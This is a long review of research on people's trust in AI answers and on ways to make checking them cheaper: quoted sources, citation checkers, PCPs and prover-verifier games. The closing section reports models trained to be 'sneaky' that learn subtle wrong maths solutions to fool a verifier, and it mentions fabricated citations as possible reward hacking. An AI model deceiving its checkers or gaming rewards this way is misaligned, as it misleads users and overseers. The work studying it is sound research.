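Some people say they would trust an AI tool's work without checking it after very little experience with the tool. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people, mostly software engineering students and researchers, to spend about 15 minutes with an AI tool for literature reviews. The tool made users approve its work at several stages. Afterwards, participants rated how much they would trust its summaries without further human checking. Of the 63, 22 (35%) chose 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral, and 19 chose 1 or 2. People who expected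 the tool to save more time tended to trust it more, though Islam and colleagues think this partly reflects a general attitude to AI, since nobody had completed a review. The ratings measured trust, not behaviour, so some of those who chose 4 or 5 might still check a summary before publishing it.

### What people conclude from an error

When Ryser and colleagues asked how errors had affected trust in ChatGPT, 49% of participants reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. Some in the last group had not known that chatbots invent things until the survey showed them an example. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". This participant generalized from a single error, which is reasonable for somebody who had assumed chatbots don't make any. Participants who reported no change may have been careless or may have already allowed for such errors.

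In the film study, one participant stopped using the automatic checking tool for the rest of the session after its first verdict was wrong. The researchers had planted six claims in the article, so they could score some of the tool's other verdicts. The tool was right on 56 of 79 (71%), compared with 76% for the participants. It was right on 44 of 45 verdicts about true claims but only 12 of 29 about misleading ones, most of which it approved.

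The participant lost little by dropping the tool, because the chart tool could answer many of the same questions. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that the dropped tool's other verdicts were also wrong. That tool was good at looking up numbers but poor at noticing when an article drew an unsupported conclusion from them. A user who knew which of these two kinds of claim had caused the error could have kept using the tool for the other.

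Other participants ignored the tool's charts, which were often broken or badly scaled, but still trusted its written conclusions. This can be sensible, since a model can calculate a number correctly and then plot it badly. But a wrong scale could also come from a misread column that affected the conclusion.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) tested more directly whether distrust spreads between subjects. Participants used a system that answered both maths and trivia questions. The researchers made it confidently wrong on only one kind of question and measured trust on both. Trust differed between the two, so people didn't apply one opinion of the system to everything it said. Five answers with misleading confidence were enough to affect trust for a long time. Each question in these experiments covered a single subject, whereas a chatbot can mix several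 kinds of claim in one paragraph. Mock jurors, by contrast, doubted the rest of a witness's testimony after one proven error.

*Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) describes an earlier experiment in which a system suggested answers to a face recognition task. Participants lost much more trust when they had accepted a wrong suggestion than when they had rejected one. The system made the same kind of mistake in both cases, but accepting a wrong suggestion also shows that the user can't reliably spot the system's errors, which is a good reason to rely on it less.

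### What people conclude from a correct answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of how people generalise from confirmed answers. In its first experiment, 123 students answered 30 short questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Depending on the student's group, the chatbot argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation, the student gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. The fifth conversation measured how much the student still relied on the chatbot.

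Across the four experiments, students who received this feedback followed the always-correct chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Students who received no feedback evidently couldn't tell from talking to a chatbot whether it was reliable, since they followed the always-wrong one 48% of the time and the always-correct one 38%.

People relied heavily on the answers from the start. Their reliance didn't gradually grow with confirmed answers, and it fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. This matches the earlier calculation for a reader who already thinks an answer is probably careful.

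A record of correct answers also made students easier to mislead. In the first experiment, students who had seen the chatbot give four correct answers moved about 45 points towards its position in the fifth conversation, on the study's measure of confidence, and they moved just as far when that position was false. Relying on the chatbot was not unreasonable, since they knew only that it had been right four times. But they had been least sure about the fifth question, so it was hard for them to notice the error.

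These students learned the right answers without effort, whereas readers of ordinary AI answers have to look for them. Suppose a reader opens one source for every ten answers, and a quarter of citations don't support their claims, as in the 2023 audit of search engines. The reader would find one of these bad citations about once in 40 answers. Someone who trusts a chatbot until they see errors could therefore go on trusting it for a long time.

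There is less evidence on whether one correct result makes people stop checking. Ten of the 22 people in the film study stopped investigating a claim only when several tools agreed. Ten people, including some of the same ones, were convinced by a chart they had drawn themselves. A chart drawn from the data is independent evidence, but agreement between the two AI tools is weaker evidence because both ran on the same model, GPT-4.1, and could easily have made the same mistake.

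Ding and colleagues expected people to check less as they went through their ten questions, perhaps because their trust would grow, but found no decline. Ratings for the three answers before and after each check did not differ significantly either, even among people who had uncovered a random citation. But 193 checks are too few to rule out a small effect, and a participant might not have recognised an irrelevant page from its address alone.

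### An experiment that would test the inference

None of these studies tests how checking one easily verified claim affects a reader's judgment of the rest of the same answer. Jones and colleagues come closest, but their students learned whether whole answers were right and then got a new question. No study here compares how much readers change their minds with how much they should, given the evidence.

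An experiment could use a few hundred real chatbot answers in which experts had already judged every claim. Participants would read an answer like the heat pump reply and estimate the chance that each of three claims is right: the year the grant scheme opened, the size of the grant, and the advice about the radiators. Researchers would then choose at random whether to show them the official page that gives the year. Participants would estimate the chances for the other two claims again, and could spend some of their payment on a second check.

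Choosing at random who sees the page would solve the problem in the Ding experiment, because doubtful participants would be no more likely to see it than trusting ones. The experts' judgements would show how often the radiator advice is right when the year is right and when the year is wrong. Given the clustering estimated earlier, and claims that are right 92.6% of the time, confidence in the advice should rise by 0.7 points if the year is right and fall by about 9 if it is wrong. A participant who became ten points more confident about the radiators after confirming the year would be overreacting, and one who ignored a wrong year might be underreacting.

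The estimates for the size of the grant would show whether people expect related facts to be right or wrong together. If confirming the year raised their confidence in the radiator advice as much as in the size of the grant, they would be treating the check as a test of the chatbot in general. The second check would show whether finding one claim correct makes people stop checking.

If estimates typically varied by 20 points from person to person, the experiment would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise. Comparing each person's estimates before and after the check would probably reduce that number, but detecting a rise as small as 0.7 points would take many thousands of people.

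## Answer formats and automatic tools that make checking cheaper

Few readers check sources, partly because checking is slow. A reader who can settle a claim in half a minute can check most of an answer, and has to infer the reliability of only the small part left unchecked. Developers can make checking easier by changing how an answer presents its evidence or by having software do some of the checks.

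### Quotations, direct links and copied values

The simplest format quotes the source beside the claim. If the heat pump reply quoted the sentences describing the trial's homes and their efficiency, the owner could see without opening the paper whether the trial covered old houses. *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* proposes building whole answers this way. The AI system would find the most original source, quote it with enough context, name its author and let the reader expand the quotation into the full document. A small, fast model would check that the quotation was accurate.

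A genuine quotation can still fail to support the sentence next to it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) studies clinical answers that quote medical guidelines, and has an automatic judge check whether a claim overstates the quotation or adds something it doesn't mention. Readers can check for the same problems. For example, if a quotation gives a heat pump's output as three units of heat in well-insulated homes, "heat pumps deliver three units" overstates it, and "your radiators are large enough" adds to it.

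A text-fragment link includes a few words of the cited passage in the web address, so the browser scrolls to those words and highlights them instead of opening the page at the top. If the words aren't on the page, the browser does open it at the top, which is a reason to suspect that the model invented them or that the page has changed. Because the link takes readers straight to the supporting sentence, they may miss a caveat two paragraphs earlier.

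A system can also insert values by reference. The model writes a pointer to a cell in the energy agency's table instead of writing "5,000", and ordinary software inserts the figure. The model then can't mistype the number, but it can still point to the wrong row, such as the one for last year's grant. The owner only has to check that the row is right, which is quick if the answer shows the row's label.

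These formats work only for facts that somebody has already written down. No source states that this owner's radiators are large enough, so the AI has nothing to quote. *Designing AI factual claims* suggests labelling inferences as inferences, which would at least show the owner which claims have no source. Copyright is another obstacle. A reply to the proposal reports that Anthropic's Claude app has instructions to keep quotations to 15 words or fewer.

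### What easy checking costs

Answers that are easy to check can be less useful. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared five answer formats, from pure extracts to free prose.

| Format | Relation to the sources |
|---|---|
| Extracts | Passages from the sources, as in search results |
| Quoted answer | Short quotations joined by a few linking words |
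| Paraphrase | The same information in different words |
| Entailed summary | May omit information and draw conclusions, but adds nothing |
| Free prose | May add claims that no cited source supports |

GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer to each of 480 questions and then rewrote it in the three freer formats, so all four versions started from the same quotations. The researchers added two systems, including Google's Gemini, that attached some or all of their sources after writing the answer. Thirty-one paid online workers rated the answers and checked the citations.

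Checking took longer the further the text moved from direct quotation. Merely paraphrasing the quotations added over 40% to the time needed to verify a sentence, and some free prose took up to three times as long as the quoted version. Citations also supported fewer of the sentences. When GPT-4 wrote from memory and software found sources afterwards, the citations fully supported 43.4% of sentences. For Gemini in mid-2024, the figure was 15.0%, though workers found its answers about as useful as the entailed summaries.

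Perceived usefulness rose by about 200% from the extracts to the freest prose. That percentage is hard to interpret, because ratings ran from 1 to 3 and the largest possible rise is 200%. The workers rated how useful the answers looked, without checking whether they were true.

One example shows why people prefer freer prose. When the question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoted answer gave four quotations about the films and their directors, and the reader had to work out the answer from them. In the entailed summary, the answer was no, because one director was Argentine and the other British. A reader can still check that sentence against the quotations, and in this test the entailed summaries kept citation precision at 95% or higher. GPT-4 had chosen its quotations before writing, which probably helped, since the two systems that attached sources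 later did worse.

### Documents, passages and explanations

An answer can also come with a model's explanation of why it is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help people find errors. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong but plausible. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

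| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Likelihood ratio of acceptance (calculated) | 3.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

The last two rows follow from the two above them, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. The likelihood ratio compares how often people accepted right answers with how often they accepted wrong ones. At these speeds, a reader could judge six answers in five minutes with the full article or nine with the passages, and seems to lose little accuracy by using the passages.

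People were fastest with the explanations but missed most of the errors. Their overall accuracy looks respectable only because most answers were right and they accepted about 98% of those. The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in catching errors was large and statistically clear. People who saw the explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages, but they trusted the AI that wrote the answers more (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3).

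The study's design put explanations at a disadvantage. The researchers asked the same model that had produced the answers to justify each one, including the wrong ones, but they told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct. Explanations that gave the case for and against an answer might have done better. Passages also have limits. When an answer summarised several parts of an article, people did best with the full text, though the difference between them and the passage group could be due to chance.

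### Software that checks in two steps

Automatic checkers usually test separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. A program first looks for the source by requesting the web page or searching for the title in scholarly databases. It then fetches the text and asks a language model whether a passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must accept the claim too. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series, a way of approximating functions in calculus, is a finite sum. The claim cites an online calculus textbook. The link works and the book covers the subject, but it defines the series as an infinite sum.

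The first step often goes wrong. Badalova and Mayr ran five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked all the references by hand and found 33 faulty, including some that cited real works with wrong details.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
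| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Nearly a third of the references tested were faulty, and the tools' flags were right about half the time at best. If only 5% had been faulty, about one in eleven RefChecker flags would have been right. HalRef flagged sound references at the same rate as faulty ones, so its flags were no evidence of a fault. The tools misread references in PDF files, and their databases had gaps.

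A pass from RefChecker was much more informative, because 35 of the 36 references it accepted were sound. But the test was small, and passes are not always so reliable. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a checker that agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it couldn't distinguish works that don't exist from works its databases didn't cover. The researchers had a model with web search review the 31,980 citations the checker hadn't confirmed, but not the ones it had passed. Accepting the checker's passes without review had worked on earlier data but failed on the new data.

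Checking links is easier. Rao and colleagues gave models a link-testing tool, which cut the share of dead links from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links. When the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. If 20% of links went unclassified, that rate would add about two dead links per hundred.

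The second step depends on a model's judgement, which varies widely in accuracy. *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2024) tested three OpenAI models on 250 statements from journal articles, along with the works they cited. The models correctly judged whether a cited work gave full, partial or no support 50% to 70% of the time. GPT-4o, working from titles and abstracts, recognised 92% of the unsupported statements but only 14% of the fully supported ones. The newer models were too strict about small differences. For example, GPT-4 Turbo marked down a statement that gave copper as an example of a metal catalyst because the cited article didn't mention copper by name.

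Later results are mixed. For *GANDR* (2026), a system for auditing legal answers, two people labelled a set of claims and agreed on 88.5% of them. The automatic checker matched their verdict on 45.8% of the 131 claims where they agreed. It often flagged the same claims as unsupported but chose a different category of failure, so it is more useful as a warning than that figure suggests. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports that a model judging citations in Chinese legal reports had an agreement score of 0.82 with a human expert. The score for *GANDR* was 0.28. The tasks and categories differ, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence of how a checker will do in another.

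A checker's errors can also cancel out in a total, so a reader can't rely on an accurate total to judge one claim. *LLMPEDIA* reports a test in which a model had sorted 99 claims into supported, refuted and undecided, with 33 in each group. Human experts put 37, 24 and 38 in those groups. The totals are fairly close, but the model called some claims refuted when the evidence didn't mention them. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a person agreed with their automatic judge on only 80.4% of 521 bibliographic details, yet replacing the judge's labels with the person's changed the overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

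### When the checker shares the error

When one language model checks another, it may miss errors because both have learned the same mistakes. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's claims are wrong and that the checker approves every correct claim. If the checker misses 20% of the wrong claims, 2.2% of the approved claims are wrong. If it misses 80% because it shares most of the chatbot's mistaken beliefs, the figure is 8.2%, not much below the original 10%.

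*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists other known weaknesses of model judges. They tend to prefer their own output, react to irrelevant features such as length, and give inconsistent verdicts on the same material. Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, six models supplied the reference labels for relevance and support, so a high score there shows agreement with other models, which may themselves be wrong.

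The objection is strongest when the checker answers from memory. Two models trained on similar text are likely to lack the same obscure facts, and in the test by Xu and colleagues, asking models whether references exist worked worse than guessing. The objection is weaker when the checker receives the passage and only has to decide whether the claim follows from it, because that is a reading task. It doesn't apply to a database search for a title, which uses no model. An owner who wants help from a second chatbot should therefore paste in the paragraph from the trial and ask whether it supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

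### Proofs that a few random checks can test

Spot-checking works well for a kind of mathematical proof called a probabilistically checkable proof. It is written in a special, longer form, and a checker reads only a few symbols at random positions. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and if the statement is false, it rejects any supposed proof at least half the time. After ten checks with fresh random positions, the chance of accepting a proof of a false statement is less than one in 1,000. By the PCP theorem, proved in 1992, every statement with a proof that a computer can check line by line also has a proof of this kind, and the number of symbols to read stays the same however long the proof is.

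This works because the special form spreads every error across the whole text. Polynomials, which are sums of powers of x, are an example. Given values at ten different points, exactly one polynomial with no power above x⁹ passes through them all. Suppose someone records that polynomial's value at 1,000 points instead of only ten. Changing one of the original ten values changes the polynomial, and two different polynomials of this kind can meet at no more than nine points. The old and new lists therefore differ in at least 991 of 1,000 places, so comparing them at one random place finds the change more than 99% of the time, compared with 10% for the original ten values. A real checker has no correct list for comparison, so it tests whether the entries fit together and follow the rules of the proof.

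In an ordinary answer, an error in one claim doesn't show up in the others. If the radiators are too small, the grant is still 5,000. A few random checks will usually miss one false claim, just as they would miss a single invented reference among 60, even if the whole conclusion depends on it. Double-entry bookkeeping spreads errors slightly, because each transaction appears in two accounts and one mistyped amount makes the totals disagree.

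Rewriting the heat pump reply in the special proof form wouldn't be enough. Such a proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises under fixed rules, but it can't confirm the size of the radiators, which is a premise about a particular house. The mathematics also assumes a checker who makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person reviewing a model's answer may get even a prescribed check wrong, and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question.

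### Training models to be checkable

Researchers have tried to train models to write answers that a weaker checker can judge reliably. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up a game between two neural networks. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The more powerful prover earns a reward whenever the verifier answers yes, right or wrong. The goal is a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it of every true "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it of a false one.

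The order of play provably matters in a game between a prover and a verifier. If the prover has to commit to a strategy first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information. If the verifier commits to a checking rule before seeing the particular question, the rule is complete and sound in every equilibrium.

In one experiment, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign hidden in a grid of 100 squares. It could see only part of the grid, and the prover told it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and kept improving the prover's attempts to fool it. The verifier still scored at least 0.99 out of 1, while a verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated scored 0. The first verifier needed only one look because the prover had to point it to the right plus sign to convince it.

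In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to school maths problems, using large and small models from the GPT-4 family. They trained the small model to recognise correct solutions. They then told the large model to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it for convincing the small model with correct solutions when helpful and incorrect ones when sneaky. They alternated between training the small model and the large model over several rounds.

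OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) compared its training game with training a model only to get the right answer. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when judging solutions from the model trained only for correctness as when judging those from less heavily trained models. The game achieved about half of the accuracy gain and kept the solutions as easy to judge as before. People became better at judging the helpful solutions over the rounds, although a small model, not people, had checked solutions during training.

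They also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions. In one of OpenAI's examples, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early sneaky solution multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36, which anyone checking the arithmetic would notice. A later one calculates Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to see that the solution used 5 for Aliya's age instead of 3.

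The model trained to write checkable solutions solved about 60% of problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for their version of the earlier method. They used small models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

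Both language-model experiments used maths problems with known answers, because the training has to reward correct solutions and penalise convincing wrong ones. To train a model this way on questions like the heat pump one, developers would need radiator measurements and bills from thousands of similar houses.
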